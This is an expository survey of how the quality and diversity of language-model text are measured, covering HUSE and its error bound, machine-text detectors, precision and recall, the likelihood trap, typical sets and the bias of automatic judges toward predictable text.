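| Reddit replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Newswire sentences, temperature 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

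(The paper prints 1.02 as the last HUSE-D, but its own formula gives 0.98.)

The headline results show why HUSE is useful. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised HUSE-Q from 0.58 to 0.92, which would look like a great improvement from the ratings alone. But HUSE-D fell from 0.95 to 0.34, and HUSE fell by half. At temperature 1.0, the network wrote many clumsy or false headlines, and the ratings alone were enough to reveal them. At 0.7, its headlines were about as typical as the human ones, but the network gave them much higher likelihoods than it gave human headlines with similar ratings, so the classifier could use likelihood to tell them apart.

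The sample is small, so some of the differences could be chance. If the 200 predictions were independent, which is only roughly true, a HUSE near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.06. The drop for headlines, from 0.53 to 0.26, is more than three standard errors of the difference, but the drop for Reddit replies, from 0.56 to 0.49, is less than one. Lowering the temperature clearly made the replies less diverse and more typical, but it may not have worsened the overall match.

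Hashimoto and colleagues left out beam search, which looks for the most likely whole sentence instead of drawing one at random. It produces so little variety that HUSE would be about 0.

They also conclude that sampling at temperature 1.0 always produces diverse text, so human ratings are enough to test systems that sample this way. The story endings don't support this, because a HUSE-Q of 0.15 means that HUSE-D must be at least 0.85. The other three tasks support it, but only for networks trained solely to imitate text. Developers now usually train models further on human preferences, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that such models write less varied text than their base models. Ratings alone could therefore miss a severe lack of variety in a current chatbot, even at temperature 1.0.

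To test how stable the scores were, the researchers recalculated them from parts of their data. Fifty test examples were often enough, but the number of raters mattered more. Ten raters per text were enough for the story endings, which were easy to tell apart, while the headlines needed more than twenty. Using too few raters also tends to make a model look better than it is, because noisy ratings carry less information, which raises the upper bound. The full design needs 4,000 ratings for the first system, which would cost $160 at the researchers' rate of a dollar for 25 ratings. Each further system tested on the same contexts would need 2,000 more, because the ratings of the references can be reused.

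### A low score is evidence, a high one is not

HUSE is an upper bound on L*, so a low score shows that a model's texts differ from the reference texts, even if the raters were careless. A high score may mean that the model's texts match the reference texts, or only that these two features don't distinguish them. For instance, a model that invents facts could score close to 1 if the raters overlook the inventions and the likelihoods don't separate the false headlines from the reference headlines either.

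Classifiers that read the text itself now give a much tighter bound on L*, at least for long texts. For any classifier, the share of human texts it attributes to a machine plus the share of machine texts it attributes to a person equals twice its error rate in the guessing game, so this sum is an upper bound on L*. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave ordinary language models a document and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully machine-written texts in 24 public datasets and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones, so L* for that collection is at most about 0.03. If HUSE were 0.86 on the same texts, the gap would only reflect differences that its two features don't capture.

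The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. One of them, Pangram, made no mistakes on 495 human passages and 297 machine passages written from a basic prompt. When the models had five samples of an author's work and instructions to imitate the style, Pangram missed 10% of their passages overall and 25% of the scientific ones. These results give upper bounds on L* of 0.10 and 0.25. Style imitation may bring a model closer to human writers, but a better detector could lower these bounds.

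Text length strongly affects the bound because small habits add up. If a phrase occurs independently in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of a person's, a classifier that looks only for that phrase has an error rate of 40% on one sentence, which gives a bound of 0.80. With a majority vote, the bound falls to 0.31 over 25 sentences and 0.04 over 101, even though a reader might not care about the habit. Detectors do less well on short texts. Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot* describes tests by Jabarian and Imas in which three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages of under 50 words. HUSE was designed for single sentences, which are even shorter, so detector results have not established L* for them.

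For essays and stories, though, L* has become a poor way to rank models. If every model scores close to 0, L* can't show which one writes better or with more variety. The difference between human and model text also goes beyond stock phrases. Desai and colleagues asked the models to judge who had supplied a document's ideas (its claims, events and organisation, not its wording), and the best models were right about 90% of the time.

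### When the reference is the wrong target

L* falls whenever a model departs from the reference distribution, even if its outputs are better. Suppose one in ten of the writers' headlines is weak, and a model matches the writers except that it never produces weak ones. Anyone who sees a weak headline then knows that a person wrote it, and HUSE-Q falls to 0.90. A model whose output is 10% gibberish also scores 0.90. HUSE-Q measures how well ratings separate the model's headlines from the writers', but not which are rated higher.

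An earlier draft by Hashimoto and colleagues contains a real example. For a story about the Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon's stroke, the network wrote "Sharon undergoing emergency operation", which got an average rating of 4.9, while the human reference, "Timeline of Sharon era", got 2.9. In the same draft, the researchers acknowledged that people may want stories that are better than the average human one. They proposed restricting the classifier to differences that matter for the task, but left this for later because, they said, machines didn't yet write as well as people. Using experts as the reference writers would raise the standard, but a model that surpassed the experts would still lose points.

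The word "typical" causes a related problem. On the rating form, a correct but surprising headline belongs under "Rare", one step above headlines with false facts. That rating is right for estimating how often good writers would produce the headline, but not for judging how good it is.

The effect is large if we swap the columns of the four-headline example, so that the good writers produce A 70% of the time, B 28%, and C and D 1% each, while the model produces each headline a quarter of the time. All four are still good. Raters who judge typicality correctly will give C and D low ratings, so the ratings alone are enough to tell that half of the model's headlines are unlikely to be human. HUSE-Q is 0.52 and HUSE-D is 1. A model with more variety than the writers therefore appears to have a quality problem and no diversity problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*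 (2026) found that models can be more varied than the human texts they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

Asking raters about quality instead would not fully separate the two ideas. The same paper cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses that a base model finds likely, even among equally correct ones. If ratings partly follow likelihood, HUSE's two features overlap, and the second adds less than it seems to. (Whether likelihood is itself a sign of quality is a separate question.)

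### Likelihoods that nobody can obtain

HUSE needs the model's likelihood for both the human references and its own outputs. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely provide both. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, note that some services return the probability of the text they generate. But they know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both several years old, that gives probabilities for words the user chooses. Without those, an evaluator can place the model's outputs in the plane but not the references.

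Even if a closed service supplied some probabilities, they would be hard to interpret. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a provider may add hidden instructions to the prompt, filter the output, or use an undisclosed sampling method, any of which changes p_model. A model with public weights avoids this problem because the evaluator can run it, choose the sampling settings and calculate the likelihood of any text. If those settings exclude unlikely tokens, a reference that contains one has probability zero and a log-likelihood of minus infinity. The evaluator must then substitute a very low number, but the text is easy to classify because the model could not have generated it with those settings.

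Models that reason before they answer pose a harder problem, even with public weights. Such a model first generates a chain of reasoning, r, and then an answer that depends on it. Many different chains can lead to the same headline, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

p_model(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r).

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) explains that there are far too many possible chains to add up. An evaluator can instead sample some chains and average the probability that each gives to the headline. That estimate is right on average, but if only one chain in 10,000 leads to the reference headline, a hundred samples will miss such a chain 99% of the time.

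*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) instead uses a lower bound, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. This bound can be far too low. For example, if two chains are equally likely and the headline has probability 0.9 after one and 0.001 after the other, its true probability is about 0.45, but the bound gives 0.03. The gap is largest when different chains lead to different answers, as one would hope they do in a model with varied output.

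An approximate likelihood doesn't invalidate HUSE, because any substitute that depends only on the context and the text still gives an upper bound on L*. But the evaluator must compute it the same way for model outputs and references. If each output were scored with the chain of reasoning that produced it, and each reference with a newly sampled chain, the outputs would tend to have higher likelihoods merely because their chains led to them. The classifier could then use this difference to separate outputs from references even if the model matched the writers perfectly, and the score could fall below L*.

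### Later scores with the same aim

The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) presented HUSE as a score for creative and open-ended tasks such as dialogue and stories. Few later papers, if any, seem to have calculated it for new systems, probably in large part because doing so requires new human ratings and the model's likelihoods. Researchers have continued to measure quality and diversity together but have replaced one or more of HUSE's components.

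When each context has many short human answers, researchers can measure total variation distance directly. *Learning to vary* (2025) does this for the next word in a passage, using 2,687 contexts from 55 texts. It compares the share of people who chose each word with the word's share among 40 samples from the model, so it needs neither ratings nor likelihoods. It also measures how much people disagree among themselves. This baseline is essential because two groups of 40 people drawn from the same four-headline writers would appear about 0.15 apart by chance alone.

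Whole texts rarely repeat, so other methods compare samples by similarity, as MAUVE does. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) uses two scores from image generation. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that fall within the range of human texts, and recall is the share of human texts that fall within the range of the model's outputs. With enough samples, the uneven model would score perfectly on both because it occasionally produces C and D, whereas HUSE-D depends on how often it produces them. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) propose a similar pair of scores. When they applied these to artificial mathematics problems, a lower diversity score was associated with lower accuracy in models trained on those problems. There is no comparable evidence that HUSE's diversity score predicts anything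 useful.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng) uses likelihoods from a separate base model that processes the outputs one after another. If the outputs are repetitive, the later ones become easy to predict. The method works for closed models and for models that reason, since it doesn't need the probabilities of the model under test. But it has no human reference, so variety alone raises the score, whether or not good writers would vary in the same way.

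Human raters are the most expensive part of such a score, and language models can partly replace them. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), four models compared pairs of texts, and nine people compared the openings of texts from twelve generators and a human source. The best of the four models ranked the sources much as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.67, while another showed almost no agreement with them. The paper recommends using such judges only alongside a check on diversity because, like HUSE-Q, they measure only quality.

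Some recent scores don't compare models with human writers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts diversity only among outputs that pass a quality threshold. *NoveltyBench* (2025) groups outputs that people would consider equivalent and combines the number of groups with their quality. Ten requests to the uneven model would yield 2.2 different headlines on average, compared with 3.8 from ten good writers. Unlike HUSE, a count like this doesn't lower a model's score for being better or more varied than people. But it requires someone to decide which headlines are different, which HUSE doesn't.

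## Can a population score say what is wrong with one output?

HUSE is one number for a whole model, but an evaluator computes it from 200 points, each of which is a text anyone can read. Hashimoto and colleagues plotted these points for the headline task, with the network's likelihood on the horizontal axis and the average human rating on the vertical axis. They picked out three stories to show different kinds of result.

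### Three headlines

One story reported that two new vaccines work against rotavirus, which kills many infants in poor countries. The network produced a garbled headline, "two new vaccines in the poor countries were effective against go-it-alone", followed by "study says". Its average rating was 2.6, compared with 4.3 for the human headline. The researchers call this a quality failure, and this output is indeed faulty. But the rating alone was enough to find the fault, so the likelihood and the classifier added nothing.

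In another story, the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, had dismissed their president and general manager. The human headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", was rated 4.3. At temperature 0.7 the network was extremely unlikely to produce it, partly because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to the two jobs. The researchers call this a diversity failure. The point on the plot is a headline that the network didn't write, so no output is at fault. The network's own headline also got 4.3, even though it named one of the jobs twice ("president GM and general manager").

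This kind of point can still help a developer, because it suggests that the network is missing some subtler paraphrases. But a low likelihood for one reference doesn't prove that anything is missing. If a story has 1,000 equally likely good headlines, even a perfect model gives each a probability of only 0.1%. To show a gap, the evaluator has to know that good writers would produce the headline more often than the model does, and a rating of 4.3 is only a rough guide to that.

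The third story was about Agassi's withdrawal. The network's headline got a rating of 5.3 and the human one 4.9, and the network also gave the human headline a high probability. The classifier therefore couldn't tell the two apart, but this shows only that they have similar ratings and likelihoods.

### A good headline that looks machine-written

In the four-headline example, the chance that a good writer produced a given headline was 26% for A, 47% for B and 96% for C and D. Nothing is wrong with A, but the best classifier attributes it to the model because the model writes it nearly three times as often as people do.

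A developer who blocked every headline for which this probability is below one half would block A and B, which are all good and make up 98% of the model's output. A gibberish headline would also fall below one half, because good writers never produce it. A low probability can therefore mean either a bad text or a good text that the model overuses, and only the rating distinguishes the two.

A different filter could correct the imbalance by keeping every copy of C and D, but only 3.6% of the copies of B and 1.4% of the copies of A, chosen at random. The four headlines would then be equally common in what remained. But the filter would discard 96 of every 100 headlines, all of them good. It would also keep some copies of A and discard others that are identical, so nothing in a headline's text could justify the decision.

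### Why HUSE gives no error bar for one text

At temperature 1.0, the classifier mislabelled 26.5% of the headlines, but the chance of error can vary from one headline to another. The error rate would be the same if the classifier were always right on 47% of the headlines and guessed on the other 53%. The real plot looks at least partly like this. Human and machine texts are essentially indistinguishable in a cluster of short, predictable headlines, such as "Nadal pulls out of Sydney International", while many badly written headlines are easy to identify.

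An evaluator could look instead at the 16 neighbours that decide a headline's label. If 12 of them came from the network, the estimated chance that this one did too is 75%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. But the neighbours are headlines for other stories with similar ratings and likelihoods. Testing more headlines would make both the average and this local estimate more precise, but a headline in a part of the plot where the two sources are evenly mixed would still be equally likely to have come from either.

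### Precision describes outputs, and recall describes human texts

Precision and recall come closer to single items, because each is an average of yes-or-no marks. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed the pair because a single number can't separate different kinds of failure. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, gave a simpler method for images, which also works for text:

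1. Take equal numbers of human texts and model outputs, and treat the embedding of each as a point in space.
2. Draw a sphere around each human text that just reaches its k-th nearest human neighbour. Together, the spheres form the human region.
3. Mark each output 1 if it lies in the human region and 0 if it doesn't. The average mark is precision.
4. Draw the same kind of spheres around the outputs, and mark each human text 1 if it lies in the region they form. The average mark is recall.

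A precision mark belongs to one output, so a developer can look up which outputs failed. A recall mark belongs to one human text. A zero means that the model produced nothing close to that text so, as with the Bills headline, no particular output is at fault.

Even a precision mark can be unreliable for one text. Suppose four human texts lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 10, and the sphere around each text reaches its nearest neighbour. The sphere around the isolated text at 10 has a radius of 7, so an output at 6 counts as human-like although the nearest human text is three units away. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point out that such errors hardly affect an average, since few outputs land in these sparse areas, but can make the score of a single image very inaccurate.

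The realism score ranks single images, which a yes-or-no mark can't do. It divides each sphere's radius by the output's distance from that sphere's centre and keeps the highest result. A score of 1 or more puts an output inside the region, so the output at 6, which scores 7/4 = 1.75, wrongly counts as inside. To avoid such errors, the method ignores the larger half of the spheres. In the example, only the spheres around 0 and 1 remain, and the output at 6 drops to 0.2. But an output at 10.1, almost identical to a real human text, drops from 70 to 0.11. The correction makes the score safer for typical outputs by penalising unusual ones, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to recognise a wide range of good answers.

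*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* applied this method to language models. It used embeddings from GPT-2, an early language model, and 4,000 outputs at a time, because the scores became stable only at about 3,000. In one test, the reference texts were news articles about world affairs and sport. One simulated model produced only world news, and another added business and technology. MAUVE, which compares two collections of text with a single number, gave them almost the same score, but precision and recall showed which one lacked variety and which one included topics outside the reference.

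However, the method can miss errors in a single output because it pools the human texts from all contexts and never compares an output with its own prompt. A good tennis headline would lie in the human region even if the model had written it for the vaccine story. A false headline such as "Agassi withdraws from French Open" would probably lie there too, since its embedding is likely to be close to that of the true one.

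### Auditing single samples

*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* extends the sample-level idea. Ordinary recall can give the uneven model a perfect score. The paper's β-recall measures the share of human texts covered by the most typical share β of the model's outputs. The most typical 70% of the uneven model's outputs are all copies of A, which makes up only 25% of human headlines, so the model scores 25% where a perfect model would score 70%. This reveals the shortfall, but the zeros still belong to human copies of B, C and D. A matching score, α-precision, marks each output by whether it lies among the most typical share α of human texts.

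An experiment with images of handwritten digits shows the same division. The researchers gradually replaced the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. The recall score fell, but the precision score didn't change, because each image was still a good image of a digit.

The paper also uses the marks to audit a model, which means discarding its bad samples one at a time. The researchers generated artificial records based on Brazilian COVID-19 patients and trained a program on them to predict which patients would die. After the audit, the program's accuracy on real patients rose from 0.76 to 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit used precision and a test for copying, but not recall, because discarding samples can't add missing ones.

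The copying test finds a fault that a quality rating would miss. It flags an output that is closer to some training record than that record is to any other training record. In a competition to generate artificial intensive-care data, the winning entry had added random noise to real patients' records, and the test rated it among the least original. The paper tested these methods on patient records, time series and images, but not on text.

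In text, recall marks have helped show what a model leaves out. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared Harry Potter stories by five fairly small open models with stories by fans. At temperature 1.0, 96% of the models' stories lay in the human region, compared with 90% of a fresh sample of human stories, so the models' stories looked slightly more human when judged one at a time. But they came close to only 53% of the human stories in the reference sample, while the fresh human sample came close to about 89%.

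For one model, the researchers then compared the 1,085 human passages it had reached with the 915 it had missed. The missed passages had less dialogue, more sentence fragments, fewer of the series' own characters and more characters from outside the series. Some of these differences may be due to the data, because the human passages were excerpts from a fan fiction site, while the models wrote complete short stories on request.

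Marking a single human passage as reached is also fairly loose evidence that the model wrote something similar. Two people and two language models compared human passages marked as reached with the nearest model passages. They found the events clearly similar only 32% of the time, compared with 42% for the nearest pairs of human passages.

### Judging one context at a time

An evaluator can also ask whether a model's answers to a single context vary as much as people's do. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, did this with datasets that have at least five human answers for each context. They drew ten answers from the model and measured the distance between pairs of answers in three ways:

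- Lexical distance is the share of words, or short runs of words, in the two texts that have no match in the other. The two Agassi headlines have 13 words in total, and seven have no match, so the distance is 0.54.
- Syntactic distance does the same with parts of speech, such as noun and verb.
- Semantic distance compares the embeddings of the two texts.

For each context, they compared the distances among the model's answers with the distances among the human ones.

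| Task | Contexts | Human answers per context | Model | Model's variety compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-German translation | 500 | 10 | Opus-MT | Much lower |
| Text simplification | 2,000 | 10 | Flan-T5 | Somewhat lower |
| Stories | 759 | 5 to 92 | GPT-2 | Moderately higher |
| Dialogue | 1,028 | 5 | DialoGPT | Moderately higher |

Because the comparison is separate for each context, a developer can find the contexts where the model's outputs vary too little or too much. Ten people translated the phrase "reacted cautiously" into German in six different ways, but all ten of the model's translations used *vorsichtig reagiert*, and none of them was wrong. In one dialogue, a speaker says he has to take a business call. The human replies all told him to go ahead, while the model's replies varied much more and included "You don't need a business call. You need a friend".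 The excess variety came from bad answers, which a rater could also have caught by judging each reply separately.

The four-headline example shows how many samples such a comparison needs. If the distance is 0 for two identical headlines and 1 for two different ones, the average distance is 0.75 among good writers and 0.43 for the uneven model. With ten headlines from each, the difference of 0.32 is only about two standard errors, even though the model is severely uneven. With forty from each, it is nearly five standard errors.

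Giulianelli and colleagues also measured the distances between model answers and human answers. This is necessary because a model that wrote four wrong headlines equally often would have the same internal variety as the good writers, 0.75. Its average distance from the human headlines would be 1, which would reveal the problem. But measuring distance from the human headlines can't replace measuring internal variety, because a model that writes only A has an average distance of 0.75 from the human headlines, the same as the average distance among the human headlines themselves.

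This matters for one of the study's main findings, that common ways of sampling more cautiously had little effect on how well a model matched human variety. The main evidence was the distance between model and human answers, which can stay the same while a model's own answers become more alike. Matching human variety also doesn't guarantee good answers. In one dialogue the researchers describe, the model's replies to a marriage proposal had about the right spread, but several were incoherent.

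Nobody seems to have repeated this study in the same form with current models, and the result for open-ended tasks would probably be different now. GPT-2 and DialoGPT imitated text without training on human preferences. In *NoveltyBench*, eight researchers from one university gave more varied answers to 100 prompts than most of the 20 newer models did, even though the group was fairly uniform. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) used a single word-fluency task, in which people produced 476 different words and the most varied model produced 226. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that model texts were less varied than human texts in four of five kinds of language, all except conversation. But it pooled the texts of each kind, so its figures don't show whether a model repeats itself on a particular prompt.

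### Scores for how unusual one output is

Some methods give a single passage a score for originality. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a Kafka story in which a man asks a policeman for directions, and collected 100 continuations. In 50 of them the policeman tells him to take the second left, and 16 mention a bakery. Someone who read only one continuation would have no reason to object to either detail.

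To score a story event, the researchers cut the story off before it happens, have a model write many new continuations, and use GPT-4 to count how many contain a similar event. The score is the negative logarithm of that share. An event that recurs in half the continuations scores 0.69, and one that recurs in 2% scores 3.9. The full method averages the results over several cut-off points, with more weight on the earlier ones, because an event that recurs when the model is given little of the story is especially predictable. The scores agreed moderately well with how surprising people found the events.

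An originality score for a single answer can miss how similar that answer is to others. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models. In one test, participants list unusual uses for an everyday object, and the originality score depends on how far an answer is from the prompt in meaning. The models matched or beat the people when each answer was scored alone, but different models' answers were much more alike than different people's.

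*NoveltyBench* deals with repetition by scoring answers in order. The first answer of each kind receives a score for its quality, and later equivalents score zero. If the uneven model writes A twice, the first copy scores well and the second scores zero, although the two texts are identical.

Scores like these depend on the other outputs as well as on the text itself. Headline A makes up 70% of the uneven model's output, 25% of a perfect model's, and all the output of a model that can write nothing else. Someone who reads only A can't tell which of the three wrote it. An evaluator can therefore judge a model's diversity on one story only by collecting enough headlines for it.

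## Does a model's likelihood show whether a text is good?

A diversity score needs many outputs, but a program can calculate the likelihood of a single headline in one pass through the model, without a rater or a reference text. If likely texts were reliably good, a developer could use likelihood to filter outputs with very little computation.

Judging headlines by likelihood would be a mistake in the four-headline example. The uneven model gives A a log-likelihood of −0.36 and C a log-likelihood of −4.61, though both deserve 5 out of 5. A filter that kept only headlines above −2 would discard C and D, the two that the model already produces too rarely. But real outputs also include bad texts, and likelihood might still help to find those.

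### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020). The model received the first 20 words of a news article or other web text and generated the next 30 tokens. The researchers chose 100 continuations with a wide range of likelihoods, and crowdworkers rated each on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

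Average ratings rose with log-likelihood until about −58 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. Their examples include three continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu. The last column below gives the probability each token would have if all 30 tokens in the continuation had the same probability.

| Continuation | Log-likelihood | Probability per token |
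|---|---|---|
| A jumble of names and letters | −229 | 0.05% |
| A sensible sentence about phoning the company | −86 | 6% |
| (Turning point in the ratings) | −58 | 14% |
| Mostly a copy of the complaint itself | −23 | 46% |

Once a text starts to copy an earlier sentence, each following token is easy to predict, so a model gives the copy a high likelihood even if it is pointless.

The rise and fall is more certain than the position of the turning point. The researchers plotted only twenty averages of five sentences each, and such ratings are noisy. In a separate check, five people rated each of 150 similar sets of continuations and agreed only weakly on which were better (0.196, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The turning point may also depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues estimate that under 0.5% of the model's own samples lie above −58, but report that nearly half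 do for some prompts.

### The likeliest text is not a typical one

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times, the most likely sequence is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of each toss.

| Heads | Log-likelihood of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Chance of this many heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −51.1 | 1 | 1 in 1.5 × 10²² |
| 80 | −59.2 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 95,000 |
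| 60 | −67.3 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 8.1% |
| 40 | −75.4 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 1 in 41,000 |

All heads is 11 million times more likely than any particular sequence with 60 heads, but so many sequences have about 60 heads that one of them almost always comes up. About 97% of the time, the number of heads is between 50 and 70, which puts the log-likelihood between −71 and −63.

A source's entropy, H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), is the average negative log-likelihood of its outputs. For the 100 tosses it is 67.3, which is also the negative log-likelihood of a sequence with exactly 60 heads. Sequences whose negative log-likelihood is close to the entropy make up the typical set, and the all-heads sequence is far outside it.

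Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, apply the same idea to text. They propose that people find a text natural when its negative log-likelihood is close to the entropy of human language, dull when it is much more predictable than that, and hard to follow when it is much less predictable. The coin example explains why a search for the likeliest text finds something that the model would almost never produce by sampling (in translation, they note, often an empty string). But it doesn't prove their proposal, because a rare text isn't necessarily a bad one.

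Meister and colleagues tested the proposal by using one model to write stories and another to summarise news articles, with several methods of choosing words. Five people rated each of 200 texts per method and task. The best-rated texts and the human references clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to be much more predictable. However, fewer than 5% of the texts were clearly less predictable than the entropy, so the study provides little evidence about such texts. The researchers also acknowledge that the mathematics of typical sets doesn't strictly apply to neural language models, because the models' outputs don't behave like a long series of similar tosses.

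### Comparing decoding methods at equal diversity

A decoding method is a rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Besides lowering the temperature, developers can use top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens, or nucleus sampling, which allows the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. All three methods make outputs more likely and less varied. Comparing them at one setting each can mislead, because the setting that looks best may only be the one that favors likely tokens most strongly.

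Zhang and colleagues avoided this by comparing methods at equal entropy. They define the goal as

G = Q + λH,

where Q is the average human rating, H is the entropy of the outputs, and λ is how much diversity matters for the task. Entropy notices the lost headlines that an average rating misses. It is 1.39 for the good writers, 0.70 for the uneven model and 0 for a model that writes only A. But varied gibberish has high entropy too, so the number needs a rating beside it.

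The experiment tested four decoding methods at five settings each, with ten outputs per setting for each of 48 contexts. This produced nearly 10,000 texts and over 38,000 paired comparisons. Sampling directly from the model gave the most variety and the lowest ratings. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling were about equally good when entropy was high. When entropy was low, nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k and then temperature.

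The fourth method, selective sampling, relied directly on the likelihood of whole texts. It discarded texts whose likelihood was above the turning point and favoured the likelier ones among the rest. It consistently did worse than the other three methods, though it should have done well if likelihood were a good guide to quality below the turning point. One possible reason is that the same cut-off doesn't suit every prompt.

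Equally likely texts can also differ in quality. When the researchers paired texts with the same likelihood, raters preferred those sampled at temperature 0.7 to those sampled directly from the model. For example, four tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a joint likelihood of 0.0081. So do three tokens at 0.9 and one at about 0.011, but the second text contains one very odd choice. Lowering the temperature makes such choices rarer, but the likelihood of the whole text doesn't show whether it contains one.

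An unlikely word isn't always a mistake, though. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open models could have produced the tokens in human stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles under common sampling settings. The human token was usually one of the model's two most likely. But top-k sampling with k = 10 excluded 18% of the human tokens, and nucleus sampling at 90% excluded 8%. If each exclusion were independent of the others, nucleus sampling could reproduce only about 8% of 30-token human passages, though Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that they may not be independent. A filter that rejects every text with an unlikely word would therefore reject much ordinary human writing.

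### Models trained on human preferences

Training on human preferences usually pushes a model towards texts that score highly with a reward model, a network that predicts which texts people will prefer. In the resulting models, likelihood and reward can pull in opposite directions. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the idealised result of such training:

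log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − constant.

Here q is the trained model's probability for a text, p is the original model's, r is the reward, and β controls how far training may move the model. In a large sample from the trained model, the average of log q is nearly fixed, for the same reason that the coin almost always gives about 60 heads. The average of log p plus the average of r/β must then be nearly fixed too. If β is 0.1, a sample whose texts average 5 lower in log-likelihood under the original model should average 0.5 higher in reward.

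This result applies to whole samples, not single texts. A relation between averages can reverse among individual cases, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, and Tan and colleagues observed this reversal in their experiments. A developer therefore can't decide which of two outputs to keep just from knowing that less likely samples earn higher rewards.

For questions with a correct answer, likelihood seems most useful for catching very poor outputs. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) used a log-probability cut-off to predict which answers to mathematics and reasoning questions were correct. Accuracy rose quickly as the cut-off approached −2.5, then levelled off between −2.5 and −1. Small language models acting as judges did about as well as the cut-off, at 0.74 and 0.77. The paper recommends using likelihood to remove bad answers rather than maximising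 it.

### Do automatic judges favour predictable text?

Likelihood can also affect a score when nobody has chosen to use it. An automatic judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. The judge assigns some likelihood to any text it reads, and this may influence its judgement.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether models favour text they find predictable. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, and had eight models judge the same pairs. For the six open models, they calculated each answer's perplexity under the judge and grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Later tests with Llama models gave a similar result.

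Those four judges favoured low-perplexity answers about as strongly whether or not one of the answers was their own. A model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model, so Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges' known preference for their own outputs is really a preference for predictable text. GPT-4 showed the strongest bias toward its own answers. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so their explanation remains untested for the most biased judge.

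Newer results suggest that predictability is only part of the cause. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether programs passed particular tests. Even among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, nine open models were 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own program as in an unrelated model's. On simple writing instructions and medical conversations, the ratios were close to 1. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which paired answers in different languages, one judge's preferences had a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to pick an English answer if the other was in Chinese.

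Some apparent self-preference may reflect judges' uncertainty on hard questions rather than bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate that this uncertainty accounts for about 90% of apparent self-preference.

### Does training change the judge as much as the writer?

Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes a model's writing more predictable, partly because the human preferences used in training favour familiar text. If post-training also makes the model favour predictable writing when it acts as a judge, a model that learned to write more originally might get no credit for it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tests whether post-training has this effect on judging, using two families of fairly small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Their developers published the base model and a version after each later stage: training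 on example answers, training on ranked pairs of answers and, for OLMo-2, a final stage of reinforcement learning.

Each of the seven versions generated 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured how predictable each version's writing was by calculating each story's surprise under the other family's base model. Surprise is the story's average negative log-likelihood per token, given the prompt.

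Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The base models couldn't follow instructions, so the researchers showed the model two stories, A and B, followed by the start of a sentence naming the better one, and compared its probabilities for the two letters. They repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the results. The slope in the table is how much the probability of picking a story changes when its surprise rises by 1 relative to the other story's, with length held fixed. The researchers calculated this surprise using the base model of the family that wrote the stories. A negative slope means the judge favours predictable stories.

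| Version | Surprise of its stories, against base | Slope as a judge |
|---|---|---|
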